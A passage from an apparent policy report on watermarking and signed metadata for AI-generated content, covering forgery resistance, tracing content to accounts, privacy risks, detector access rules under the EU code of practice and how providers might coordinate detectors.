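The third approach is to accept the strict definition and build the mark on a digital signature. As with signed metadata, anyone can then run the attribution test, but only the provider can create content that passes it. The signature can also go inside the content. Puccetti describes a text scheme in which the software regenerates each passage until its words encode the right bits. This approach again reduces robustness. Lin and colleagues note that the earlier text watermarks with signatures, which were undetectable to anyone without the key,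 were unforgeable but did not survive editing.

### Marks that anyone can check

A newspaper or a court would prefer a watermark it could check without asking the provider. Publishing the key of an ordinary watermark makes that possible, and Zhao and colleagues see no harm in doing so if the only aims are good output and few accidental errors. But in many schemes the key that detects the mark can also create it, so publishing the key would enable forgery.

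Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues looked for an image watermark that would be robust, unforgeable and checkable by anyone. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, from February 2025, they report that no existing scheme had all three properties. It is easy to make a watermark that is unforgeable and publicly checkable. The provider ignores the last binary digit of every colour value in the picture, signs the rest, and stores the signature in those last digits. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the picture looks the same because each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. But ordinary JPEG compression scrambles the last digits and destroys the mark.

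To make the mark robust, the provider has to sign something that compression doesn't change. The design by Fairoze and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its limits under editing, uses a fingerprint, a compact description of how a picture looks. The provider signs the fingerprint and hides both the fingerprint and the signature in a robust watermark. The verifier extracts them, checks the signature, and compares the extracted fingerprint with a new one computed from the picture. Fairoze and colleagues prove that such a mark can be built if three components exist: a signature that nobody can fake, a robust watermark with enough room for the fingerprint and signature, and a fingerprint for which nobody can find a different picture that matches.

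Digital signatures already meet the first condition, but fitting them into a watermark is harder. At the usual level of security, a compact signature takes 384 or 512 bits, and the fingerprint needs space too, whereas the public watermark they considered held at most about 200 bits. They don't expect this to be the obstacle in the end, because capacities are growing and a provider could keep the data in an online database and hide only a reference in the picture. However, nobody could then check the picture while the database was offline.

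The weak point is the fingerprint. If anyone can check the mark, a forger also has the network that computes the fingerprints and can use it to search for invisible changes that make two different pictures match. Fairoze and colleagues tested leading networks on pairs of pictures, some showing the same image and some not. They scored each network by how often it rated a matching pair as more alike than a non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5. One of the best, SSCD, scored 0.986. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 out of 255, it scored 0.057, meaning it almost always rated the non-matching pair as more alike.

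Outside the laboratory, Apple put a fingerprinting network on users' devices in 2021 to look for known images of child sexual abuse, and similar attacks, which made different pictures match, soon appeared. In the tests, more capable networks resisted attack somewhat better, so general progress in computer vision may eventually produce one that is resistant enough. But the correlation between capability and resistance was weak, and a determined forger would improve on the basic attack used.

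For text, the 2026 construction by Lin and colleagues has a version that anyone can check, but it tolerates less editing than the secret-key version. The secret-key version survives substitutions in a fixed share of the symbols, while the share that the public version is guaranteed to survive shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows. Puccetti also judges publicly verifiable text watermarks less robust than those with secret keys.

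### Why a watermark plus signed metadata leaves a gap

Puccetti's comparison of marking methods for the European Commission finds the same conflict in a different way. Marks that survive heavy editing can be forged, and unforgeable marks are easy to remove. Each requirement in Article 50 can be met by at least one method, but no method meets them all.

The natural response is to use both a watermark and a signed note, as Puccetti recommends for general-purpose text generators. Suppose the provider issues the medicine leaflet as a PDF with a watermark in the words and a signed note attached to the file. If somebody changes "Never" to "Always" and leaves the note in place, the hash no longer matches, which reveals the change. A forger would therefore delete the note first. The leaflet would then have a valid watermark and no note, as it would if an honest reader had copied the text into an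 email.

If the verifier attributes the leaflet based on the watermark alone, it blames the provider for the forger's sentence. If it refuses to attribute anything without a valid note, it protects the provider, but the watermark can no longer help when a note is lost, which was the reason for adding it. The combination works only if the two marks support different conclusions, with each mark serving one test in the two-test design. The watermark can show that the provider's system was probably involved at some point, but only the signed note can show that the system produced this exact file.

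### What forgers have achieved

Puccetti cites a 2024 study by Jovanović and colleagues in which outsiders learned enough about text watermarks to forge them, using only repeated queries to the marked models. Gu and colleagues found in 2023 that a model trained on watermarked text can start producing watermarked text, so one company's mark may appear in the output of another company's model without anyone intending to forge it. Puccetti nevertheless gives text watermarks the second-best of five grades for secrecy (signed metadata gets the best), reasoning that outsiders can learn them only in part and need considerable expertise to do so.

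Forging image watermarks has become easier. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, October 2025) reports forging the common kind of watermark, which providers add after generating an image, using a single marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking model. Forgers have also succeeded against watermarks set during generation, but *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (June 2026) identifies a basic limit on how faithful these forgeries can be when the forger has to use a substitute for the provider's model.

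Wang and colleagues published the most recent results in November 2026, from tests in which the forger had the provider's own image model. The forger either added the mark to an existing picture or generated a new picture carrying it. SemBind, an earlier defence against forgery, accepted up to 55.0% of the altered pictures and up to 46.2% of the generated ones. The team's own system, Tripwire-WM, accepted none of the altered pictures and at most 1.8% of the generated ones. It still accepted at least 99% of genuine images, with the threshold set for one false alarm in a million.

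Tripwire-WM hides a coded description of the picture's content alongside the watermark. If a forger copies the mark onto another picture, the description is copied too and doesn't match the new content. The detector can therefore report the forgery. By contrast, SemBind treats the forgeries it catches as ordinary unmarked images, so the provider isn't alerted. A Tripwire-WM alert also points to the genuine image that the forger used, and the provider can then investigate, change its keys or warn platforms. Earlier alarms were impractical. One caught less than a quarter of the newly generated forgeries and falsely flagged about 97% of genuine images that had only been blurred.

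These results come from one team's tests of its own system, and they depend on keeping secret both the watermark key and the network that writes the descriptions, which has no mathematical guarantee behind it. Wang and colleagues also assume that the forger cannot query the detector, which would not hold if the detector were open to the public. Because the check compares the general content of two pictures, it might miss a small but decisive change, such as a different name on a placard.

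### When forgery resistance becomes a duty

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) already commits its signatories to keeping their signing keys confidential and assessing how well their marks withstand copying and tampering. These commitments extend only to what is technically feasible. A strict duty would make the provider answerable for the result, but it would mainly add administrative work.

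Resisting forgery starts with protecting the signing keys. The code makes an exception where a provider cannot handle the key securely, for example when the software runs on the user's own computer. That exception is sensible for a labelling rule, but it would undermine a strict duty to resist forgery, because anyone who extracted the key from one laptop could sign as the provider. The provider would have to give such software separate keys, and verifiers would have to treat signatures made with them as weak evidence.

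A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular private key signed the file. Anyone can create a key pair and label it with a famous company's name. Someone therefore has to maintain a list of trusted certificates, each tying a public key to a company whose identity has been checked, and decide which companies belong on it. Watermarks with secret keys have no such list, so verifiers have to rely on the provider to say which key is its own.

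Signing keys can also leak. Puccetti treats this as manageable, since the provider can declare signatures made with a leaked key invalid, but doing so could also invalidate files signed before the leak. The code requires a time stamp with each signature wherever the system has access to the current time. Older signatures can stay valid if an independent service issues the stamp, but if the provider's own software writes the date, a thief with the key can enter any date.

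A leaked watermark key does more damage. Most watermarks carry no date, so anything with the old mark might be a forgery unless someone can produce a copy from before the leak. Changing the key protects only later content, and the provider can't stop checking for the old mark because the code requires any replacement detector to recognise content marked earlier. It would be sensible to keep reporting the old mark as a sign of AI, with a warning that it no longer shows who made the content.

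People also need a way to contest a false attribution. The code helps by requiring providers to supply, on request, the detection result as a signed file containing a hash of the content, the identity of the detector and the time. The signed file proves what the detector reported about that content, but not that the report was correct. The person has to keep the file, because the provider must delete its own copy as soon as the test is over. Signatories must also follow up substantiated faults that outsiders report, which obliges a provider to repair its system but doesn't give a photographer or an accused student a hearing. A strict duty would have to specify who decides the complaint and how quickly, and whether the provider must disclose the recovered original or the result of a strict test. It would also have to cover platforms, since correcting the detector's result doesn't remove a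 wrong label from a photograph.

A mark might become part of the evidence in a court dispute over who wrote a text, but how much weight it deserves is unsettled. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* points out that detection of text watermarks is probabilistic, that only the provider with the key can run the test, and that nobody can independently confirm the result. Forgery aside, Anthropic calls a detected Claude mark "not fully conclusive", since Claude may only have edited the text and somebody may have changed it afterwards.

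If marks can be forged, a positive result is much weaker evidence than the detector's advertised error rates suggest, and an expert who quoted only the false positive rate would badly mislead a court. For example, if a detector recognises 99% of a provider's images and wrongly flags one unmarked image in a million, a positive result is 990,000 times as likely for an image from that provider as for one from elsewhere. But if one in a hundred disputed images from elsewhere carries a forged mark that the detector accepts, the ratio falls to about 99, and lowering the false positive rate would hardly raise it.

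Rules of evidence could address some of this by specifying what each result may support. A robust watermark would count as evidence that an AI system was involved, but only a valid signature or a strict match would count as evidence that a particular provider's system produced this exact file. A missing mark or a failed strict test would not count as proof of innocence, because editing easily causes both. If a provider sued over a defamatory image denies having made it, the court would need an independent expert with access to the key, because otherwise only the provider could run the test.

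## Tracing content to a provider, a model or a user

A court that accepts a mark as evidence against a provider may next want to know who asked for the content. Whether the mark can help identify that person depends largely on how many possible sources the detector has to tell apart.

The least specific mark shows only that some AI system was involved. Providers could do this by sharing one key, but then any of them could forge the mark they all use, and a single leak would compromise it for all of them. If each provider has its own key, a match identifies the provider. Claude's watermark works this way, and Anthropic explains that its key cannot be used to tell whether another company's AI wrote a text. A provider can also give each model its own key, or reserve part of the payload for a model number (seven bits can distinguish 128 models). This helps the provider identify which version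 gave a dangerous answer, without identifying the customer.

A provider can identify an account by giving each customer a separate key or by putting an account number in the payload. It can identify a single generation (one answer to one prompt) by putting a unique number in the payload or by logging all its outputs and searching the log. China, California and India have rules on identifiers in AI content, but an identifier may not be traceable to a person.

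### What a billion keys cost

Suppose a provider has a billion accounts and gives each one its own key for Aaronson's text scheme. To trace a text, the detector computes the score for every key and picks the account with the highest. If an unmarked text has a probability p of passing with any one key, Fernandez gives the probability that it passes with at least one of M keys as

1 − (1 − p)^M

If the false positive rate for each account, p, is one in a thousand, the detector would match a page from any novel to about a million of a provider's billion accounts. To keep the total false positive rate at one in a thousand, the provider has to lower p to about one in 10^12. The score must then be 7.0 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, instead of 3.1.

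In the earlier example, where the model usually had a real choice of words, each marked word added at least 0.19 points to the score on average. Over T words, the score therefore rises by about 0.19√T standard deviations. The table lists the number of words needed for the expected score to reach the threshold.

| What the detector has to tell apart | Number of candidates | False positive rate allowed per test | Words needed |
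|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's text from everything else | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 255 |
| Twenty suspects' accounts | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 400 |
| A hundred models | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 490 |
| A billion accounts | 10^9 | 1 in 10^12 | 1,320 |
| A thousand answers from each of a billion accounts | 10^12 | 1 in 10^15 | 1,680 |

These lengths come from a normal approximation to the score's distribution. The exact distribution has a slightly fatter upper tail, which raises the length needed to about 290 words for a single key and about 1,500 for a billion accounts. Even at these lengths, only about half the texts would pass, because the calculation uses the average score.

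Each tenfold increase in the number of accounts adds only about 120 words to the length of text needed, so tracing may be possible for long documents. But most emails, posts and chat messages are far shorter than 1,300 words. Tracing is easier if investigators already have a list of suspects based on other evidence, not on scanning every account for a high score.

Fernandez tested identification with 1,000 simulated users who generated 100 texts each, and simulated larger services by adding unused keys. The texts averaged 149 tokens, and the total false positive rate was one in a million. With 100 users, the detector identified the source of 56% of texts marked with Aaronson's scheme and 64% of those marked with green lists. With 10,000 users, the figures fell to 46% and 55%. The detector never attributed a flagged text to the wrong user. These results are much better than the table would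 suggest, probably because the test used a small model, whose word choices are less predictable. They also apply only to unedited texts.

### Putting an account number in the text

Testing every customer's key to trace a text takes a lot of computing. In *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) considered it too slow for routine detection, given that ChatGPT reportedly had 180 million monthly users. They propose writing an account number into the text in binary. Thirty bits are enough for a billion accounts, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. The provider holds two keys for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and marks the text with the 30 keys that match the customer's number. The detector then tests 60 keys instead of a billion.

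Running fewer tests doesn't reduce the amount of text needed. In a simple design, each word carries evidence about one bit, so a text of 1,320 words has 44 words for each bit of a 30-bit account number. On the assumptions of the worked example, the right key would score higher than the wrong one about 82% of the time for each bit, and all 30 bits would be correct in roughly one text in 400. Getting the whole number right half the time would take about 6,400 words without an error-correcting code. Cohen and colleagues designed their scheme so that adding an account number does not weaken ordinary detection, although identifying the account takes a longer text than detecting the watermark.

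*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a better design, in which every word carries some evidence about every bit. At each step, the software splits the vocabulary in two once for each bit of the account number. A word gets a point for every split in which it falls on the side that matches that bit, and the software favours words with many points. The detector then takes a majority vote across the words to recover each bit. With payloads of 32 and 64 bits, a refined version recovered the whole number more often than the six earlier methods that could handle those lengths.

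Editing corrupted the embedded number, however. Gloaguen and colleagues put 32 bits into texts of 250 to 350 tokens and then deleted a tenth of the words. Their own method did best, with 70.7% of the bits correct. If the errors were independent, all 32 bits would be right in about one text in 65,000. After GPT-5 mini paraphrased the texts, 50.9% of the bits were correct, hardly better than guessing. They regard embedding a robust payload in text as an open problem, at least at these lengths and with little effect on the writing.

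A decoder that only reads off the bits also returns a number for text that has no watermark. On a page from a novel, the 30 bits would be random, but with a billion accounts about 93% of all possible numbers belong to somebody, so the result would probably match a real account. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise most earlier studies for testing only watermarked texts, where this problem can't arise. Adding check bits, which work like the check digit in a bank account number, would reduce these false matches. With ten check bits, about one random number in a thousand would still pass, but the text would have to carry 40 bits.

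*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) instead divides the words between two watermarks. A hash of the preceding words determines whether the next word carries the provider's general mark or the account's mark. The detector first checks for the general mark with a single key, so adding customers no longer makes it more likely to flag human writing. In the basic version, it then names the account with the highest score, even if the marked text is too short to trace and that score is low. A stricter version names an account only if its score also reaches a minimum. A tracing system should use the stricter version, since naming nobody does less harm than naming the wrong person.

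Images are much easier to trace. *CLaW* (2026) describes a detector that reads the payload from an image, compares it with every registered user's string, and accepts the best match only if it is unlikely to be due to chance. The extractor runs only once, and comparing short bit strings is quick even with a billion users. The formula in *CLaW* gives the false positive rate for one user's string, so a provider with a billion users has to divide the total rate it will accept by a billion. For a 256-bit watermark and a total false positive rate of 1%, that raises the threshold from 148 matching bits to 182, or 71%. In the small PixelSeal test described earlier, the compressed images would easily pass this higher threshold. All five noisy images passed the lower one, but only two would pass the higher one.

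### Searching a log

If a provider records the account and time with each output, its log can identify a single generation without any watermark payload. An exact copy of one unusual sentence may be enough to find the entry, whereas a watermark would need well over a thousand words. A common sentence is much less useful, since a search for the opening of a standard cover letter might match outputs from thousands of customers.

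To find edited copies, the provider has to search for similar content as well as exact matches. It can do this by storing a fingerprint of each output, but at large scale the search has to be approximate and will miss some copies. Fernandez notes that even playing a recording 25% faster can change its fingerprint. According to the law firm PLMJ, the EU code of practice treats logging as better suited to text and fingerprinting to sound and pictures.

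Logs and payloads endanger privacy in different ways. A payload puts the customer's number in every text the customer publishes, though the provider needs only a table that links numbers to accounts. Logging keeps personal identifiers out of the published text, but the provider then holds a searchable record of what its customers generated.

### Collusion and framing

Customers can defeat watermarks that carry account numbers by combining their copies. Suppose one account has the number 0110 and another has 0011. If both customers get marked versions of the same picture, they can compare them to find where the marks differ, then combine parts of each to produce 0111, which may be a third customer's number. Two users seldom get the same picture from an image generator, but both could ask it to retouch the same photograph. With 30-bit numbers and a billion accounts, nearly every combination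 would point to somebody.

The cryptographers Boneh and Shaw studied this problem in the 1990s. Cohen and colleagues explain Boneh and Shaw's solution with the example of a film distributor who sends advance copies to reviewers and hides a different code in each copy, with one symbol per scene. Reviewers who want to leak the film can combine scenes from several copies. The codes are longer than ordinary serial numbers, and the extra length ensures that any such mixture still resembles at least one guilty reviewer's code more than an innocent reviewer's. The codes work against up to a chosen number of colluders, provided they use only scenes from their own copies. The distributor can't count on catching more than one colluder, because the group can always leak a single copy unchanged.

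Cohen and colleagues apply such codes to text. If three people combine outputs from their own accounts into a legal brief, the scheme identifies at least one of them and no innocent customer, provided enough marked text survives. The amount of text needed grows somewhat faster than the square of the number of colluders, so guarding against ten takes more than 25 times as much text as guarding against two. Embedding an account number takes a long document even without protection against collusion, so collusion-proof tracing of ordinary text looks impractical.

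A company that distributes individually marked copies of an image model faces the same attack when customers merge their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that current marks may hold too few bits for codes of this kind, and that the codes identify the customers responsible only after the merge. Its proposed method instead makes the merged model unusable.

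Innocent people face a worse danger if outsiders can forge the mark. As the previous section described, forgers have copied an image watermark after seeing only one marked picture. Someone who wanted to harm a journalist could copy the mark from an AI illustration the journalist had published onto an illegal image, then send that image to the police. Suspicion would fall on the journalist if the mark identified the account, whereas a mark that identified only the provider would cause trouble for the company.

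Even a genuine mark can point to the wrong person, because it identifies the account that generated the content, not whoever published or changed it. In the medicine leaflet example, the trace would lead to the customer who requested the correct version, not to the person who replaced "Never" with "Always". If someone steals an account, everything they generate with it carries the account owner's mark.

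### The privacy objection

Tracing would threaten privacy even if it were always accurate. Fu and Russell give the example of people who ask a language model to reword a text so that nobody can recognise its author. If the watermark contained an account number, the reworded text would reveal the author's account. A whistleblower who stripped the metadata from such a document would not remove the number, because the watermark is in the wording.

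C2PA (2024) acknowledges similar dangers in its *Harm, Misuse, and Abuse Assessment*. For example, a government could track political dissidents through online stores of signed metadata, or demand that the operators hand over sensitive records. C2PA rates this harm as high in severity and low to moderate in likelihood, and rates the loss of anonymity as high in both. It also gives the highest rating on every scale to the risk that people cannot contest a wrong result. These ratings are judgements rather than counts of actual cases, but they come from the organisation that maintains the standard.

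The online stores exist because files often lose their metadata. A program can use a watermark or fingerprint to find the stored copy of a file's note and reattach it. If an activist publishes a picture and then removes the location from its note, the program may find the earlier version and restore the location. C2PA advises companies to explain this trade-off to creators and to keep certain additions to the note optional. The World Privacy Forum warns that products built on the standard can override such protections, and that not all creators want to be identified. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses scenarios involving journalists, human rights defenders and filmmakers to argue that provenance systems without safeguards could increase surveillance.

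European data protection law also gives providers a reason to leave account numbers out of watermarks. An account number is personal data if the provider can link it to a customer, and the General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process only the personal data they need for a stated purpose. Telling readers that a picture came from an AI system does not require recording who requested it. According to PLMJ, the EU code recommends adding further metadata to files only if it contains no personal data.

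This is why Nemecek and colleagues would limit baseline certification to keys that identify a provider or a model. Their draft scorecard gives most properties up to five points, but the rule on keys is pass or fail, so a provider that traces its users presumably couldn't compensate with a high score on robustness. They also concede that their proposal could serve surveillance, since tracing requires the same durable marks and reliable detectors as labelling.

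Anthropic has chosen the limited kind of mark, which it says cannot be traced to a user. It lists law enforcement among the bodies that can apply to use the detector, but a positive result would not identify an account. That assurance covers only the watermark, and police may be able to obtain a provider's ordinary account records in other ways.

### The case for tracing

Cohen and colleagues defend tracing with the example of a romance scam, in which a chatbot persuades lonely people to send money. The victims are unlikely to check messages for watermarks, and if one messaging platform bans the bot, the scammer can move to another. If a watermark linked the messages to the scammer's account with the AI provider, the provider could close the account and the police might find its owner. Tracing is fairly feasible in this case because a scam may produce thousands of words from one account,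 and a detector can combine the evidence from all the messages. A single 50-word threat would be too short to trace by watermark.

Tracing could also reduce another kind of surveillance. Fu and Russell suggest that providers could identify spammers from the spam itself and close their accounts, without monitoring every customer's requests. They would require the provider to disclose the tracing. This would reduce surveillance only if the provider then stopped monitoring requests, and a provider that wants to refuse dangerous requests has a reason to continue.

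The argument is more persuasive for child sexual abuse imagery. PhotoDNA recognises only known images, so it can't identify a newly generated one. If the image had a watermark containing an account number, investigators could trace it to that account the first time they saw it. The crime is grave enough to justify an intrusive search, and image watermarks can hold the number. But tracing would miss offenders who use their own computers to run a model that doesn't add watermarks, and it might lead only to a false name.

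Providers also have a commercial motive to trace text to users. Fernandez found that a model trained on another model's watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark, and that a payload embedded in the watermark can survive too. The researchers recovered the payload more accurately when a larger share of the training text was watermarked. A company that embedded account numbers in its watermarks could therefore find out which customer had collected its model's answers to train a rival.

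Investigators can often identify a user without an account-level watermark. In the romance scam, the police could ask the messaging platform who controls the scammer's profile, or ask the AI provider to search any logs it keeps. The watermark is most useful when content has been shared many times and nobody knows where it first appeared, but such content has also had more chances to lose its mark.

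### When tracing becomes a duty

If a provider may choose whether to trace, it can limit tracing to long documents or images and abandon it where it fails. A strict duty to trace would require a result for every customer, which the provider could deliver only by keeping a register of customers' identities. An account number is of little use to the police if the customer signed up with a throwaway email address. To link accounts to real people, the provider would have to check identity documents, which would end anonymous use for everyone, including the great majority who do nothing wrong.

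When a business builds an app on another company's model, the model's provider may know the business but not the app's users. The business would therefore also have to keep its own register and send the provider a number for each user. Tracing content to a user would then involve both companies, and the law would have to specify which of them is responsible for a mistake.

The legislature would then have to decide how long companies keep the link between number and person. A watermark doesn't expire, but its number no longer identifies anyone once the register entry is deleted. If companies delete entries after a year, a fraud discovered in the second year can't be traced to a person. If they keep them for ten years, a data breach or a new government could expose who wrote a decade of text. Nemecek and colleagues would also limit how long companies keep records of detector searches, which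 can themselves be revealing. For example, an employer's search for the source of a leaked memo shows that the employer has the memo and is looking for the leaker.

Access to the register needs its own legal procedure. An ordinary detector could report only the provider, and a separate office could look up the account once a court had approved the request. The court should know how much text the match rests on, how many accounts the detector searched and how likely a false match was, because a score that is convincing among 20 suspects may mean nothing among a billion customers. It should also require other evidence, since the mark can't show who was using the account. The person named would need to be told, and an independent expert would need to check whether the mark was forged.

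Finally, the duty would need the separate legal basis that Nemecek and colleagues call for, since a rule on labelling doesn't justify identifying users. The law would have to name the offences that justify a trace and to forbid other uses of the register. Otherwise, a company that built the register to help catch fraudsters could use it to find out which customer had written an anonymous complaint about the company.

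## Who may run the detector, and how providers coordinate

Every use of a watermark, from labelling a picture to tracing a customer, starts with someone running a detector. Most detectors need the provider's secret key, so only the provider can run them. If the provider gives nobody else access, the people who see the content can't use the mark, but if it gives everyone access, anyone trying to remove or forge the mark can use the detector to check whether they have succeeded.

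OpenAI's figures for its text watermark suggest how much access to a detector helps someone remove a mark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages with a false positive target of 1%, but only 17% after somebody has changed a quarter of the words. A student who makes those changes without access to the detector still runs a 17% risk of detection, but one who can query it can try again after each positive result until a version passes. If every attempt has the same chance, this takes 1.2 attempts on average.

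Forgers with access to a detector can exploit its false positives. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, a forger who submits 69 unrelated unmarked passages has an even chance of getting at least one reported as marked. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the forger would need about 693,000 passages for the same chance. With a limit of 100 queries a day, that would take less than a day in the first case and about 19 years in the second. A detector that returns a score helps forgers more than one that only answers yes or no, because they can replace one word at a time and keep each change that raises the score.

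### From a published detector to a sealed one

The European Commission's code of practice lets its signatories offer a detector as a public specification, as software or as an online service. With a specification or software, people can test content on their own computers, so a journalist doesn't have to send out an unpublished document. Local testing works well for signed metadata, since the public key can check a signature but not create one. With most watermarks, though, the provider would have to publish the secret key or hide it in software that a skilled attacker could reverse-engineer. The provider also can't limit how many queries people run on their own computers.

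Publishing the method is much safer than publishing the key. Google has released open-source code for its text watermark, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation*. Other developers can use the code with their own keys without getting access to Google's.

An online service keeps the key on the provider's servers. If the general public may see the content, the code requires that they also be able to use the detector. Access is free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users when its running costs are substantial. Regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get unlimited free queries.

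That last rule is hard to reconcile with the code's advice to use rate limits against attacks. Somebody who steals a newsroom's login could query the detector without limit. The provider could look for long runs of nearly identical submissions, but it must delete the content immediately after each test. The code lets it keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to prevent abuse. It is unclear whether minimal data would include a fingerprint of each submission, and such runs would be hard to spot without fingerprints.

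For free-form text (text that isn't inside a file such as a PDF), the code lets a provider restrict its watermark detector to verified experts who apply for access, until more reliable detectors become the state of the art. The main reason given is that the results may mislead people. This is a better reason than secrecy, because restricting access does fairly little to prevent removal. InfoQ reports that tools for removing marks spread among developers within hours of the August launch, and a tool that rewords text can work without querying a detector. Restricting access does keep unreliable results away from people who would treat them as proof, but it puts the accused at a disadvantage, since a university can apply to test an essay and the student who wrote it probably can't.

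An auditor could instead receive a sealed detector, a protected machine that contains the program and the key but keeps anyone from reading the key. The auditor could test any number of items without the provider learning which ones. The provider would have to trust the seal, since breaking it would expose the key. The auditor would have to check that the sealed program matched the one in public use, for example by running both on the same samples.

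Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, asked how a detector would stay available if its developer went out of business. The code requires a signatory that stops offering its own detector without a replacement to hand it to the market surveillance authorities, with safeguards for security and confidentiality. The authorities could then still test old content, though the public might not be able to.

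When the provider runs the detector, everyone else has to trust the result it reports. A provider sued over a defamatory image could falsely report that it found no mark. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement about a secret without revealing the secret, could prevent this. The provider would first publish a commitment to its key, a value that fixes the key without disclosing it. For each submission, it would return the result with a proof that the published detection program gives that result when run with the committed key. Anyone could check the proof. The proof would take far more computing for images, where it would have to cover every step of a neural network, than for a text scheme like Aaronson's, where the program only adds up one term per word.

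A provider could cheat by committing to a key it never uses, then correctly proving that no content matches it. An auditor could catch this by generating new content through an ordinary account and checking that the detector recognises it. The proofs also don't stop people from using detection results to help them remove or forge a watermark, so the service would still need query limits.

### Twenty providers, twenty detectors

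A text detector with the wrong key recomputes random numbers that are unrelated to the words, so it scores another company's watermarked text about the same as human writing. Two companies can therefore use the same method without being able to read each other's marks. For example, Anthropic uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text for Claude, but with its own key. For images, an extractor trained to read one company's pattern generally can't decode a pattern from a different embedder.

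Signed metadata is much easier to check, because any program that supports C2PA can read the metadata of every company that uses the standard. Srinivasan warned in January 2024 that people checking for watermarks would have to try one tool after another and still not know whether they had missed the right one. IPTC, the standards body for the news media, says in its commentary on the code that fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each provider's system.

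If twenty providers each run a detector with a 1% false positive rate, and the errors are independent, a page written by a person has an 18% chance of triggering at least one of them. To bring the total back to 1%, each provider would have to lower its own rate to 0.05%. In the worked example from earlier sections, that stricter rate doubles the length at which a detector catches half of all marked texts, from about 145 words to 290.

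The checker also gives twenty companies a copy of the document, which is a serious problem if the document is a leaked memo. Twenty negative results don't show that a person wrote it, since editing may have destroyed the watermark or the author may have used a generator that doesn't add one.

Knowing which service produced a text may not be enough to choose the right detector either. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that Anthropic's watermark is also in text that customers generate through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Someone who knew only that a text came from Google Cloud might query Google's detector and get a negative result.

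### Ways to connect the detectors

Puccetti suggests a central verifier that a trusted authority would run and providers could join voluntarily. Users would submit text through a single website. The verifier would first look for signed metadata and, if the signature is valid, show the metadata's contents. Otherwise it would forward the text to every participating provider, and each would run its own detector. The authority would also set common standards, and in return providers could receive a guarantee that their systems meet Article 50's requirements.

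Participants in a technical workshop for Puccetti's study objected that a single standard might demand too much of providers. The decentralised version replaces the single verifier with several trusted third parties, and an authority only decides who qualifies. Each third party could set its own standards and might cover only some providers. This is easier for companies to join, but users would again be unsure whether they had checked with the right third party.

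Either kind of verifier also helps attackers, because a single query returns results from many detectors. If providers see only the verifier's requests, they can't tell users apart, so the verifier has to enforce the query limits. This arrangement can improve privacy, since providers don't need to know who is asking.

With a common query standard, providers agree on the format of requests and results, so anyone can write a program that sends a file to every provider without a middleman. The program still has to query every detector unless something in the content narrows the search.

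A signpost, which is a second, publicly readable mark, can indicate which detector to use. About 190 organisations have signed the code, according to Anthropic. Eight bits would be enough to give each of them a number, even if they all ran their own detectors, and an image watermark can hold 256 bits. Text has much less room. With a simple design and the assumptions of the worked example, a text would need about 820 words for all eight bits to be read correctly half the time, even if the signpost used every word and left none for the provider's own mark. Testing 190 separate keys would need only about 400 words, with a total false positive rate of 1%. A signpost for free-form text may therefore save queries but make detection worse.

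Because everyone can read the signpost, attackers can test as often as they like whether they have removed it. They may also be able to replace it with another company's, which would send the checker to the wrong provider. If that provider finds no watermark, the checker should query the others. This takes longer than following a correct signpost but is no worse than having none.

In a consortium detector, several providers build one service that detects all their watermarks. The consortium could forward each query to its members, much as a central verifier does, or hold their keys and run the tests itself. Holding the keys makes the service faster and keeps it working when a member's server fails, but puts all the keys in one place.

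If all providers shared one watermark, a single test would cover them all, and false alarms would no longer accumulate across separate tests. The shared watermark would have the same drawbacks as any shared key, described in the section on tracing.

The table compares the keys and the responsibilities. Under the code, a signatory that relies on a shared or third-party detector remains responsible for complying with the AI Act. The code sets no compensation for anyone harmed by a wrong result, so the last column gives the most natural division of responsibility.

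| Remedy | Who holds the secret keys | What one leak costs | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central verifier | Each provider | One provider's mark becomes forgeable | The provider for its detector, the authority for forwarding and reporting |
| Decentralised verifiers | Each provider | One provider's mark becomes forgeable | The provider for its detector, the third party for forwarding and reporting |
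| Common query standard | Each provider | One provider's mark becomes forgeable | The provider for its detector, the maker of the checking program for misreporting |
| Signpost | Each provider (the signpost itself is public) | One provider's main mark becomes forgeable | The provider for its detector; for a forged signpost, the forger |
| Consortium detector | The consortium, if it runs the tests | Every member's mark may become forgeable | The members, who need a contract to divide the cost |
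| One shared watermark | Every provider | The common mark becomes forgeable everywhere | Hard to assign, because the mark identifies no company |

Remedies that leave the keys with the providers look safest. A query standard combined with signposts for images, sound and video would spare checkers most of the work without gathering the keys in one place, where they would be a target for theft. Small providers might still prefer a consortium, because running a reliable detection service alone is expensive.

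### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have deployed

When Srinivasan wrote in January 2024, SynthID was an experimental tool for images from Google's own models. Google DeepMind published the text version in *Nature* later that year. It had tested the watermark on part of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in how often users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. By August 2026, when Anthropic announced its own watermark, Google was using SynthID on most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

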